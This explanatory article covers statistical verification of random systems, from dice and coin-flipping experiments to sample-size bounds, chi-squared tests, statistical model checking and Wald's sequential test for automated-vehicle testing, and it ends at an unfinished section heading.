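# Verifying a stochastic system by its probability distribution: how many trials it takes and what physical testing cannot show

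## Why one result cannot show that a random system works

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification. Engineers usually do this by testing: they give the system an input and compare its output with the right answer. This works well for a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input. A stochastic (or probabilistic) system is partly random, so the same input can lead to different outputs, several of which may be acceptable. For example, a program that simulates a die is correct if each face comes up with probability one in six, and a single six is no evidence either way. An automated vehicle is a much harder case because its sensors are noisy, its software is trained on examples, and nobody controls the traffic around it. In both cases, engineers have to find out how often each result occurs to know whether the system is correct.

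### Pass-or-fail checks and frequency checks

Yoav Hollander, an engineer who checked computer hardware before he worked on automated vehicles, explained the difference with two examples in a 2016 Foretellix blog post, *Checking probabilistic components*. The first is a router, a device that receives packets of data and sends each one to the output channel given in its address. The router must never corrupt a packet, and one line of code can check this by reporting an error if the data that came out differ from the data that went in. Engineers run the router in simulation with random traffic, perhaps 20,000 times over a weekend, and then look at the runs that failed. Hollander imagined a very rare bug that appears only when two long packets arrive at the same moment while the internal buffer is full. The test traffic has to hit that combination only once, because one corrupted packet proves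 a fault.

Hollander's other example is a car that drifts over the line between two lanes running in the same direction. He considered this a small mistake, tolerable about once in 100 miles but worrying at ten times that rate. No single drift is a bug, so the check has to be on how often the car drifts.

Suppose a good car leaves its lane in one mile out of 100, and a bad car in one mile out of ten. The good car has a 99% chance of staying in its lane for a given mile and the bad car has a 90% chance, so one mile without a departure hardly helps to tell them apart. A departure is ten times as likely with the bad car, which is a reason for suspicion, but the good car also leaves its lane in about ten miles of every thousand. Even ten miles in a row without a departure do not show that a car is good, since the bad car completes ten such miles about 35% of the time.

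Nearly all pass-or-fail rules for cars are complicated by exceptions. For example, a car should stay off the sidewalk unless driving onto it is the only way to avoid hitting somebody. Hollander treated this as a separate and easier problem, because once programmers have coded the exceptions, every run can again be judged a pass or a fail. But even a carefully coded rule about a rate can't be judged from one mile.

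Deterministic software can still be hard to verify. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo point out in *ProbTest* (2025) that a deterministic program may need only one run per test input, but there can be a great many inputs. A program that makes random choices also needs repeated runs on each input.

### The basic terms

A *trial* is one run of the system that gives one outcome, such as one roll of a die or one mile driven. The *output distribution* lists every possible outcome with its probability. Christensen and colleagues describe a program that takes two steps along a line, tossing a coin to choose left or right for each. It ends two places to the left with probability 1/4, back at the start with probability 1/2, and two places to the right with probability 1/4. The *failure probability* is the chance that one trial ends in an outcome the tester counts as a failure. For the good car above,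 it is 1% per mile if leaving the lane counts as a failure.

Trials are *independent* if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the next. Two rolls of a die are independent, but two neighbouring miles often are not, because the second tends to have the same hills and low sun as the first.

The *confidence level* is how often a statistical procedure gives a correct statement over many repetitions. In 2015, New York's taxis had one crash with a death or serious injury per 134 million miles. Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner calculated in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) that a test fleet would need to drive 401.4 million miles without such a crash to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that its crash rate is at least as low. At 99% confidence, it would need 617.1 million miles. The confidence level describes the procedure, so 95% confidence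 does not mean that this particular fleet has a 95% chance of being safe.

The *operational profile* is how often each condition occurs in real use. For example, a taxi might drive 30% of its miles at night and 5% in rain. Hollander called nearly the same thing "expected distributions". He distinguished these from the mixes of situations that engineers assemble to find bugs, in which rare and awkward cases occur far more often than on the road. A failure rate measured on such a mix is not the rate that passengers will experience.

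### Where the randomness comes from

Some software draws random numbers on purpose. Koopman and Wagner's example was a path planner that generates possible routes at random, scores them and picks the best. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies two more cases. One is an industrial elevator dispatcher that uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that improves on randomly varied solutions. Its simulator is deterministic, but the same passenger traffic can still lead to different elevator assignments. The other is a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a model that takes in images and a written task and turns random noise into movements. A tester who controls the random number generator can, at least in principle, switch this kind of randomness off.

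Sensors add noise that nobody programmed. A camera pointed at an unchanging scene records slightly different pixel values from one frame to the next, and computing times and message delays inside a vehicle also vary. In Valle and colleagues' third case, which used a simulated small wheeled robot, variations in image processing, computing time and communication were among the factors that could change the robot's path and even the test result.

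Conditions outside the car also affect the result. In a dispute with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over tests of automatic emergency braking, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, listed many such influences, from cloud cover, pollen and recent rain to the age of the asphalt. The list appears in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). By the Alliance's figures, road friction falls from about 0.98 at 2 °C to about 0.92 at 50 °C, and variations of this sort can shift the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. NHTSA correctly replied that some of these conditions, such as the state of the track, stay much the same between runs in the same place. Five runs on one track on one afternoon therefore test the car's sensors and software five times under nearly the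 same outside conditions, and cannot show how the car would perform in others.

A trained image recogniser may contain no randomness, so the same image can get the same answer every time. But Koopman, Kane and Black noted in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that it may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the pedestrian in another that a person can hardly distinguish from the first. Slight haze or defocus can cause the miss. Since a camera on the road practically never delivers the same image twice, the tester sees hits and misses in an unpredictable order and has to treat them as random. The probability comes from the stream of images that the car happens to encounter.

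### Tests that do not repeat

Because of all these sources of variation, an engineer who runs the same road test twice may get two different results. In 2016 Koopman and Wagner listed non-deterministic algorithms among five main challenges in testing automated vehicles. An engineer who tests the path planner alone can perhaps reproduce its behaviour by fixing its random numbers, but a whole vehicle is generally also sensitive to its starting conditions. If it starts slightly further to the left, the cameras get a different view, the planner may choose another route, and the difference grows. Koopman and Wagner thought that reproducible tests could be "essentially impossible" in real systems, and reported that engineers put significant effort into tricking a robot into showing the behaviour they wanted to examine.

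Simulators are less repeatable than one might expect of a computer program. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, between tests with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. Valle and colleagues cite later work by Amini and others on several set-ups for testing automated driving. Depending on the set-up, between 4% and 68% of the generated tests were inconsistent by one measure, and up to 74% by another. Rerunning the tests also changed the number of failures found.

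Switching simulators can also change the verdict. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), one lane-keeping system drove the same 70-metre, three-curve road in three simulators. It failed in two and passed in the third. The simulators model the world differently, so more runs in any one of them would not have removed the disagreement.

Engineers can force a simulation to repeat, which is very useful for debugging. Hollander advised fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates all its random numbers, and running everything in a single process so that timing cannot vary. But a rerun with the same seed is not a new trial. It gives the same outcome every time, so even a thousand reruns would not show how often that outcome occurs.

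Without such control, even the ordinary cycle of finding a failure, patching the software and testing again becomes unreliable. If a fault shows up in one run out of ten, the next run after a patch that does nothing will still be clean 90% of the time. Automatic debugging tools have the same weakness. Delta debugging, for example, shortens a failing test by cutting out pieces and keeping each cut if the failure still occurs, until only the necessary part is left. The standard version checks each cut with a single run. Valle and colleagues explain that with a random system, it may therefore remove a necessary piece or keep an unnecessary one. They propose running each shortened test repeatedly and comparing the failures statistically, which takes many more runs.

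A system can also pass a test by luck. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a car that avoids a pedestrian only because its random planner happened to pick a path that missed. They think a credible safety argument will probably have to show that the car passed each type of test because it operated safely.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking requires that a car not touch the target in any test run. Carmakers petitioned for a looser rule, such as five successes in seven runs. In NHTSA's own tests at 80 km/h behind a braking car, one model had avoided contact in every run and another in only two runs out of five. NHTSA refused the request in November 2024. Its standard for ordinary brakes allows several attempts, but the agency said these compensate for differences in how human test drivers press the pedal, and no human presses the pedal in the emergency braking test. It also expected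 carmakers to design in enough margin to make the remaining variation unimportant.

The table gives the chance that a car passes under different rules, if its runs are independent.

| Chance of hitting the target in one run | Passes a single run | Passes all of 5 runs | Passes at least 5 of 7 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | more than 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 97% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 65% |

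A car that hits the target one time in ten will usually pass a single run, and will nearly always pass under the rule that the carmakers wanted. Requiring success in all of five runs is stricter, but more than half of such cars would still pass. NHTSA's answer about margins works for a car that normally stops two metres short, because a scatter of half a metre won't make it hit the target. It helps less with cars near the limit, and there seem to be many of them. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 24, 2026), NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars had shown that they struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

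### What a tester may want to establish

The most detailed question a tester can ask about frequency is whether the whole output distribution is right. For the program that takes two random steps, this means checking that its three possible end points occur with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Methods for such comparisons exist, but Christensen and colleagues object that the tester must supply the correct distribution, or at least its mean and variance, and often cannot.

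A tester may instead want to know only the probability of one outcome. The result is an estimate with a margin of error, such as that a car leaves its lane in 1.3% of miles, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

Or the tester may want only an upper bound, such as "at most 1%". ProbTest, a tool built by Christensen and colleagues, checks claims of this kind. A developer specifies a property that the output should have, the highest acceptable probability of violating it, and an acceptable chance of error. The tool then calculates how many runs to make. For a limit of 1% and a 2% chance of error, it makes 390 runs, because a program that violates the property in 1% of its runs has only about a 2% chance of completing 390 without a violation.

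ProbTest stops and reports a failure at the first violation, which Christensen and colleagues treat as the discovery of a bug. But when the requirement allows violations in up to 1% of runs, a single violation does not show that the program fails it. A program that violates the property in 0.5% of its runs meets the requirement, yet it would show at least one violation in 390 runs about 86% of the time. To show that such a program meets the requirement, the tester has to make more runs and count the violations.

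## How many rolls it takes to check a die

A program that simulates a fair die can be wrong even if it passes the quickest check, which is whether the average of many rolls is close to 3.5. A die that shows only 3 and 4, each half of the time, also averages 3.5.

The tester could also check the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It is about 2.92 for a fair die and only 0.25 for the die with 3s and 4s, so this check would catch that fault. But it would miss others. For example, a die that shows 2 and 5 with probability 5/12 each, 1 and 6 with probability 1/12 each, and never 3 or 4 has exactly the same mean and variance as a fair one. To find such a fault, the tester has to count how often each face comes up.

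### The frequency of one face

Let p be the probability of a six. Score each roll 1 for a six and 0 for anything else. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). If the rolls are independent, the share of sixes in n rolls has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from p, is the square root of that. When n is large, the share follows a bell curve and falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p in 95% of experiments. Other confidence levels have other multipliers, written z. For a margin of error e, the tester sets z√(p(1 − p)/n) equal to e and solves for n:

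n = z²p(1 − p)/e²

Estimating a fair die's probability of rolling a six to within ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 5,300 rolls, and estimating it to within ±0.001 takes about 530,000. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many rolls because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rolls. Small experiments are therefore less informative than they seem. In 600 rolls, the expected number of sixes is 100, but any count from 82 to 118 is unremarkable.

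These figures are for one face. A tester who wants all six frequencies to be within ±0.01 has six chances of being wrong. A simple and safe remedy is to allow each face only a sixth of the 5% chance of error, which raises z to about 2.64 and the number of rolls to about 9,700.

### Comparing all the faces at once

The chi-squared test combines the six comparisons into one number. For each face, the tester squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the six results. The division is needed because an excess of 20 is large when the expected count is 10 but trivial when it is 10,000. For a fair six-sided die the sum averages 5, one less than the number of faces, because five counts and the total determine the sixth. The sum for a fair die exceeds 11.07 in only 5% of experiments, so a tester using a 5% significance level rejects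 any die that scores higher. If 600 rolls give 120 sixes and 96 of every other face, the sum is 4.8 and the die passes.

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the chi-squared test in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable* (Pearson, 1900). One of the paper's examples used data from the biologist Walter Weldon, who had thrown twelve dice 26,306 times and counted the fives and sixes in each throw. Pearson compared the number of throws with no fives or sixes, with one, with two and so on against the numbers expected from fair dice. The chi-squared sum was 43.87, and fair dice would produce a sum at least that large with a probability of only 0.000016. The dice had shown 106,602 fives and sixes in total, a share of 0.3377, where fair dice would average 105,224, a share of 0.3333. When Pearson repeated the comparison with 0.3377 as the true probability, the probability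 of a mismatch at least as bad rose to 0.12, so a small constant bias explains the data reasonably well.

Weldon's bias is a good benchmark for the *power* of a test, the chance that it rejects a die with a given fault. Suppose a tester rejects dice whose share of fives and sixes lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from 1/3. The tester will reject a biased die in 80% of experiments if its true share lies 0.84 standard deviations beyond that limit. To reach 80%, the gap of 0.0044 must therefore equal 2.8 standard deviations, which takes between 91,000 and 92,000 rolls. With 10,000 rolls, the tester would catch the bias only about 15% of the time. Weldon's 315,672 single rolls were more than enough, and his total lies 5.2 standard deviations from the fair value.

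That calculation assumes that the tester already suspects the fives and sixes. The six-face chi-squared test doesn't need that assumption, but it has lower power as a result. If Weldon's bias was shared equally between fives and sixes, this test would need about 150,000 rolls to detect it 80% of the time.

Most dice in shops are more biased than Weldon's. Campbell and Dolan (2020), in *Dice Questions Answered*, rolled 23 twenty-sided dice 3,000 times each, and 17 failed the chi-squared test at the 5% level. If all 23 had been fair, about one should have failed. Five of the six six-sided dice they tested passed. Campbell and Dolan also calculated how large a bias must be for the test to detect it. With 100 rolls of a twenty-sided die, the face probabilities must be off by about 33% on average, which they thought hard to achieve without loading the die. With 3,000 rolls, the figure is about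 6%. At these thresholds, a biased die's average chi-squared statistic just reaches the rejection limit, so the test detects the bias only about half the time.

They also simulated the power of the test for three of their dice. The most uneven die needed 350 rolls for a 50% chance of detection, and the least uneven needed 1,750. The second figure is probably too low, because the simulation took the frequencies in 3,000 real rolls as the true probabilities, and even a fair die looks somewhat uneven after 3,000 rolls.

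The six twenty-sided dice that passed may well be unfair by a few percent. Pearson had warned that a distribution that fits a small sample can fail to fit a larger one. Campbell and Dolan regarded 3,000 rolls as roughly the lifetime of a gaming die, so a more exact test would wear out the die.

### What the tester writes down

In 2009 Zacariah Labby, a student at the University of Chicago, repeated Weldon's experiment with a machine that threw twelve dice and photographed them. He built it, as Larsen (2010), in *Weldon’s Dice Experiment, New Editors, and Much More*, mentions, for a course on the history of statistics. One throw took about 20 seconds, and all 26,306 took a little more than six days. Because a computer counted the pips, Labby could record every face, while Weldon had only noted whether a die showed at least five. The counts are in a lecture by Huang, in *Testing Goodness of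 Fit Using Chi-Square*:

| Face | Observed | Expected from fair dice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,222 | 52,612 | +610 |
| 2 | 52,118 | 52,612 | −494 |
| 3 | 52,465 | 52,612 | −147 |
| 4 | 52,338 | 52,612 | −274 |
| 5 | 52,244 | 52,612 | −368 |
| 6 | 53,285 | 52,612 | +673 |

The chi-squared sum is 24.7, and fair dice would reach it with a probability of about 0.00016. These dice were also unfair, but in a different way from Weldon's. Pearson attributed Weldon's result to the hollowed-out pips, which make the face with six pips lighter than the face opposite. In Labby's data, both ones and sixes are too frequent. Huang reports that the dice were slightly shorter between those two faces than in the other directions, so they landed on one or the other more often.

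If Labby had counted fives and sixes together, as Weldon did, he would have missed the bias, because the surplus of sixes and the shortage of fives nearly cancel out. His dice showed 105,529 fives and sixes, which is 305 more than the fair value and only 1.2 standard deviations away from it. More rolls counted this way would have helped little.

In a similar case, the largest coin-flipping experiment to date tested a prediction made in 2007 by three mathematicians, Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery. They predicted from a physical model that a flipped coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time, because it wobbles in the air and so spends slightly longer with that side up. Pearson had once flipped a coin 24,000 times, but neither he nor most others who ran such experiments noted the starting side, so their data cannot test the prediction. *Fair coins tend to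 land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips with the starting side noted, made by 48 people who filmed themselves. The coins came up heads in 50.01% of flips, as a fair coin should, but landed on the starting side in 178,079 flips, or 50.77%.

Detecting a bias of that size with 80% power takes about 33,000 flips. An earlier attempt with 40,000 flips was still inconclusive, because one of its two flippers got 51.2% and the other 50.1%. In the new data, the bias varies from person to person, which offers an explanation. Individual shares range from 48.7% to 60.1%, although the extreme values come from people with relatively few flips.

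This affects the sample size because the formula for n assumes that every trial has the same probability. Bartoš and colleagues got an interval of 50.6% to 50.9% for the same-side probability when they treated all flips as alike, and 50.5% to 51.5%, nearly three times as wide, when they allowed for differences between people. More flips by the same 48 people could have narrowed the wider interval only a little. Given the estimated variation between people, the average for people in general would stay uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points even if each of the 48 had flipped forever, and only testing more people could reduce that uncertainty.

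The bias also faded during the experiment and had almost vanished after about 10,000 flips per person, perhaps because practice made the flips less wobbly. The researchers could not rule out tiredness or loss of attention as the cause. They recommend that future studies have many people make a few thousand flips each.

### Dice with many faces

With a thousand faces, a tester needs a single number for how far one distribution is from another. A common choice is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, where an event is any set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For the die that shows only 3 and 4, the event "3 or 4" has probability 1 instead of 1/3, so the die is at distance 2/3 from a fair one. For Weldon's dice the distance was about 0.0044,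 if the bias was spread evenly within the two groups of faces. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) gives a practical reason for using this distance. If two distributions are within ε of each other, any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the outcome has nearly the same average under both. For example, the average payout of a bet that pays between zero and one dollar differs by at most ε dollars.

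Rolling a die n times and recording how often each face comes up gives an estimate of its unknown distribution. With k equally likely faces, each estimated probability is off by about 1/√(kn), so the k errors add up to about √(k/n). This total falls to ε when n is on the order of k/ε². *Efficient average-case population recovery in the presence of insertions and deletions* (2019) states this result for every distribution over a fixed number of outcomes. Lowering the chance that the total error exceeds ε takes few extra rolls, because the number of rolls grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that chance. At 95% confidence, k/ε² rolls are enough for any die with six or more faces, and about a quarter of that is enough for very large k. A six-sided die takes up to 60,000 rolls for ε = 0.01.

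The number of rolls no longer depends on k if the tester measures closeness by ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. A bound in *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) implies that 200,000 rolls are enough to learn any distribution to within 0.01 in ℓ2 distance at 95% confidence, even with a million outcomes. But this guarantee is weak when there are many outcomes. If a program should produce a million equally likely outcomes but produces only half of them, equally often, its distribution is 0.001 from the correct one in ℓ2 distance, even though it is 0.5 away in total variation distance.

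The tester needs fewer rolls, on the order of √k/ε², if the correct distribution is already known and the only question is whether the die follows it. Liam Paninski proved this in 2008 for fair dice, and Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant extended it in 2014 to any known distribution. For fair dice, the tester counts pairs of rolls that show the same face. Two rolls of a fair k-sided die match with probability 1/k. Any unfairness raises that probability, and for a die at distance ε from fair it is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. Because n rolls contain about n²/2 pairs, evidence of unfairness accumulates long before the tester can usefully estimate the probability of any single face.

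For a thousand-sided die and ε = 0.1, about 3,200 rolls are enough to tell a fair die from one at distance 0.1 most of the time. Those rolls contain about five million pairs, and a fair die should produce about 5,000 matching pairs, give or take 70. A die at distance 0.1 averages at least 200 more. The ordinary chi-squared test is not designed for so few rolls, which average only about three per face. Huang gives the usual rule of thumb that every expected count should be at least 5, and Pearson warned that the test "becomes illusory" with very many groups.

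The test can use on the order of √k rolls only if it is allowed to reject dice that miss exact fairness by a harmless amount. No physical die is exactly fair, so a tester with enough rolls can reject every die. In practice, the tester wants to accept all nearly fair dice and reject those that are clearly unfair. Valiant and Valiant showed in 2011 that this takes on the order of k/log k rolls for fixed tolerances, which is nearly as many as learning the distribution.

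A much weaker goal is to see every outcome at least once. Once j of the k faces of a fair die have appeared, the next roll shows a new one with probability (k − j)/k, so the tester waits k/(k − j) rolls for it on average. These waits add up to k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), which grows like k ln k. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector problem. Seeing every face takes an average of 14.7 rolls for a six-sided die and about 7,500 for a thousand-sided one.

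The formula applies only if all outcomes are equally likely. If some are rarer, the wait is longer. According to an old account quoted in the blog post *another runner in the night* (2009), the Swiss astronomer Wolf threw two dice until all 21 combinations had appeared, and repeated this 1,000 times. He needed 97,899 throws in total, or about 98 per round. If the combinations were equally likely, the average would be 77. But a double such as two sixes comes up half as often as a mixed pair, and waiting for the six doubles alone takes 88 throws on average. The effect is much stronger for rare traffic situations.

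### Results on a continuous scale

Braking distances and reaction times are continuous, unlike the faces of a die, so a tester can use the cumulative distribution instead of counting each outcome. This distribution gives, for every value x, the probability of a result no greater than x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound, published in 1956, limits how far the observed distribution is likely to be from the true one. In its sharpest form, the chance that they differ by more than ε at any x is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of trials. Keeping that chance to at most 5% therefore takes about n = 1.84/ε² trials.

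For ε = 0.05 the tester needs about 740 trials, for 0.01 about 18,400, and for 0.001 about 1.84 million. After 18,400 independent stops from the same speed, an engineer would know the share of stops shorter than 30 metres, or any other length, to within one percentage point for all lengths at once. The bound holds for a distribution of any shape.

This guarantee covers only events of the form "no more than x" and, with up to twice the error, "between two values". A random number generator whose results always have an even twelfth decimal digit would pass easily, although it never produces half of the possible outcomes. Accuracy to one percentage point is also of little use in the tail of the distribution. If one stop in a thousand is dangerously long, an error of ±0.01 hides it completely, so such rare outcomes need a separate calculation.

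### Several dice, or several steps, judged together

A program that rolls three dice at a time can make each die fair on its own and still get the combinations badly wrong. For example, it could roll the first two dice fairly and then always choose the third number so that the total is divisible by six. Each die would show every face one time in six, and any two dice would look independent, but only 36 of the 216 possible combinations would ever occur.

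To rule out all faults of this kind, the tester has to treat each combination as a separate outcome. With n components of k values each, there are kⁿ combinations. The table gives the number of throws for learning and testing at ε = 0.01, without constant factors.

| Dice thrown together | Combinations | To learn the distribution (k/ε²) | To test against fair dice (√k/ε²) | To see every combination once |
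|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60,000 | 24,500 | 15 |
| 3 | 216 | 2.2 million | 147,000 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 46,656 | 467 million | 2.2 million | 529,000 |
| 10 | 60 million | 605 billion | 78 million | 1.1 billion |

Labby's machine made one throw every 20 seconds. At that speed, the test for ten dice would take about 49 years. Learning their distribution would take about 96,000 years, even if it needed only a quarter of the throws listed in the table.

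Testers need far fewer throws if they know that the ten dice do not influence one another. It is then enough to learn each die's probabilities separately to within 0.001, because the total error is at most the sum of the errors for the individual dice. Each throw rolls all ten dice, so fewer than eight million throws are enough. But assuming independence is risky. In the three-dice program, a tester who checked every pair of dice for independence would still have wrongly concluded that all three were independent.

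Successive steps of a single system multiply in the same way. In his paper, Pearson looked at how often the same colour came up several times in a row at the Monte Carlo roulette tables. The run lengths in July 1892 differed so much from those expected of a true wheel that he put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 10⁻²⁹. A count of reds and blacks alone could not have shown this, because a wheel can give each colour its proper share and still produce the wrong runs.

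Gerhold's thesis *Choice and Chance* (2018), supervised by Mariëlle Stoelinga, turned the comparison of sequences into a general method for testing software. The developer describes the required behaviour as a diagram of states, with the permitted outputs in each state and their probabilities. An algorithm derives test cases from the diagram. The tester runs each test case many times, resets the system after every run, and records the whole sequence of inputs and outputs. Any output the diagram forbids is an immediate failure. If none occurs, the tester uses a chi-squared test to compare the frequencies of the sequences with the required probabilities.

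Gerhold's example is a music player that should pick one of two songs at random, with equal probability, each time. One faulty version never plays the same song twice in a row. Both songs still get half of the plays, so counting plays doesn't reveal the fault. Checking pairs of successive songs reveals it quickly, because a correct player has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten two-song runs with no repeat within any run.

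A bias towards one song takes more runs to detect. In a sample of 100 runs of two songs each, the four possible pairs occurred 15, 24, 26 and 35 times instead of about 25 times each. The chi-squared sum of 8.08 is above 6.25, the limit at the 10% level that Gerhold chose, so the player fails. The counts almost perfectly fit a player that picks one song with probability 40% and the other with 60%, for which the sum is 0.26. At the 2% level, where the limit is 9.84, the player would have passed as fair.

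Many specifications also leave some choices open, for example by allowing either of two outputs without giving probabilities. The method then searches for the probabilities for these choices that best fit the observed frequencies, and rejects the system only if even the best fit is too poor. This search is computationally hard in general. The method also assumes that the system makes these choices with the same probabilities in every run.

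Each additional song doubles the number of possible sequences. There are more than a million possible sequences of twenty songs, so a player that goes wrong only in a pattern spanning all twenty can pass every test on shorter sequences. Gerhold proved that his method would detect any departure from the specification, given large enough samples, but the proof requires every possible test case. A system that can keep running in a loop, such as a music player, has infinitely many test cases.

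## When less than the whole distribution is enough, and when it can be proved from the code

It would take about 96,000 years with Labby's machine to learn the distribution of ten dice thrown together to within 0.01. If verifying a random system always meant learning its whole output distribution, nobody could verify anything much more complicated than a few dice.

The whole distribution is still worth demanding, because a tester who checks only selected outcomes has to know in advance which ones are harmful. Labby would have missed the bias in his dice if he had recorded only fives and sixes. Similarly, an engineer who records only whether a car leaves its lane learns nothing about how often it brakes for no reason. A small total variation distance from the correct distribution prevents such oversights by limiting the error in the probability of every event, including events that nobody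 thought of.

The severity of a harm may also be unknown, and an average can hide it. Suppose one car does $100 of damage on one trip in a hundred, and another does $10 million of damage on one trip in ten million. Both average a dollar per trip, but a tester who makes 1,000 trips with the second car will almost certainly see no damage. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) tried a milder case, in which one run in 1,000 has a very large result and the true average is 1. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. In the other experiments the large result never occurred, so a tester would have seen 500 zeros and concluded that the average was zero.

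A safety requirement often concerns a single probability, such as the chance that a car hits a pedestrian. The tester can then mark each trial yes or no and treat it like a flip of a biased coin, however many outcomes the system has. For example, estimating the probability that ten dice total more than 50, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, takes at most 18,445 throws. Labby's machine could make them in a little over four days.

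Testing a long list of requirements doesn't take many more trials than testing a short one, because the same trials can be used for every requirement. The tester divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the requirements, and the number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of the number of requirements. About 53,000 trials are enough for 1,000 requirements, and about 87,500 for a million. Verifying the whole distribution takes so many trials because k outcomes can be combined into 2ᵏ different events, and the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the number of trials grows in proportion to k.

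This reply is convincing for harms that somebody can name. To check for other harms later, a tester can keep complete records of the trials and score them again when a new kind of harm is identified. But if the tester chose the new property because something in the records looked odd, only new trials can confirm the result, since any large set of records contains some odd pattern by chance.

For severity, the tester can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound, which covers every threshold on a scale at once. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate quantiles, the values that a given share of runs do not exceed. In one example, a version of the coupon collector problem with 17 billion possible states, 1,000 simulated runs were enough to place the 30% quantile between 10 and 11 draws. For the average number of draws, the same runs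 gave a lower limit of 11.82 but no upper limit, because a rare, extremely long run could raise the average by any amount. A requirement such as "at most $1,000 of damage on 99% of trips" is therefore much easier to check than a limit on average damage.

### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists call this approach *statistical model checking*. *"Black-Box" Probabilistic Verification* (Younes, 2004) gives the example of a network that must deliver a message within 15 seconds with probability at least 0.9. The tester writes the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, so that a program can check every run. A run scores 1 if it has the property and 0 otherwise.

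*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that the tester only needs to be able to run the system, not to know how it works inside. Each run must give its answer in finite time, so "the car never crashes" needs a time limit before anyone can test it this way.

The number of runs follows from a bound that the statistician Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959. Let p be the true probability of the property and n the number of independent runs. The chance that the observed share misses p by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), the same expression as in the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound. Setting this to at most δ and solving for n gives:

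n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the probability that a simulated car stops within five seconds of detecting a pedestrian. For an error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. If the car stops in time in 17,900 of them, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the true probability is between about 96% and 98%.

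Okamoto's bound is simple but requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues recommend an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which needs no more than 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. The bell-curve formula for dice gives nearly the same number in the worst case, but it is unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. If a system fails in 1% of runs, a tester who makes 100 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the formula gives a failure probability of zero with a margin of error of zero.

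Mistakes of this kind are common in the software that engineers use. Budde and colleagues looked at ten tools that automatically set the number of runs when estimating a probability, and only two used a method guaranteed to achieve the stated confidence level. Several tools recalculated the margin of error after every run and stopped as soon as it was small enough. This makes them more likely to stop when few failures have occurred by chance, because the calculated margin is smallest then.

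### Stopping early with Wald's test

A tester can safely stop early if the stopping rule accounts for repeated looks at the data. The statistician Abraham Wald designed such a rule in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*. It decides between two possible values of a probability instead of estimating the probability.

In the earlier example, the good car leaves its lane in 1% of miles and the bad car in 10%. After each mile, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be with the bad car than with the good one. This ratio starts at 1. Each mile with a departure multiplies it by 10 (0.10/0.01), and each mile without one divides it by 1.1 (0.99/0.90).

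The tester rejects the car when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted chance of rejecting a good car and β is the permitted chance of accepting a bad one. With both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Legay and Delahaye note that these limits are approximate. One of the two error rates can be slightly higher than planned, but their sum cannot exceed the planned total. The table applies the rule to the two cars.

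| Departures so far | Accept once the total of clean miles reaches | Reject if the latest departure came after no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | never |
| 1 | 56 | never |
| 2 | 80 | 17 clean miles |
| 3 | 104 | 41 clean miles |

On average, a good car gets a verdict after about 40 miles and a bad car after about 24. A test of fixed length with the same 5% limits needs 61 miles and rejects any car with three or more departures. In return for fewer miles on average, the tester learns only which of the two rates fits better. A car that leaves its lane in 4% of miles lies between the two and can get either verdict. The calculation also assumes that miles are independent, so 31 clean miles along one empty motorway would not count as 31 trials.

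Wald's test works only if the tester can run another trial whenever the result is still undecided. Younes considered systems already in use, where the tester has a fixed set of records and cannot produce more. The tester can still calculate how strongly the records support a conclusion, but cannot guarantee a limit on the chance of error in advance. A regulator who receives a company's driving records is in this position.

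### Rare events escape both approaches

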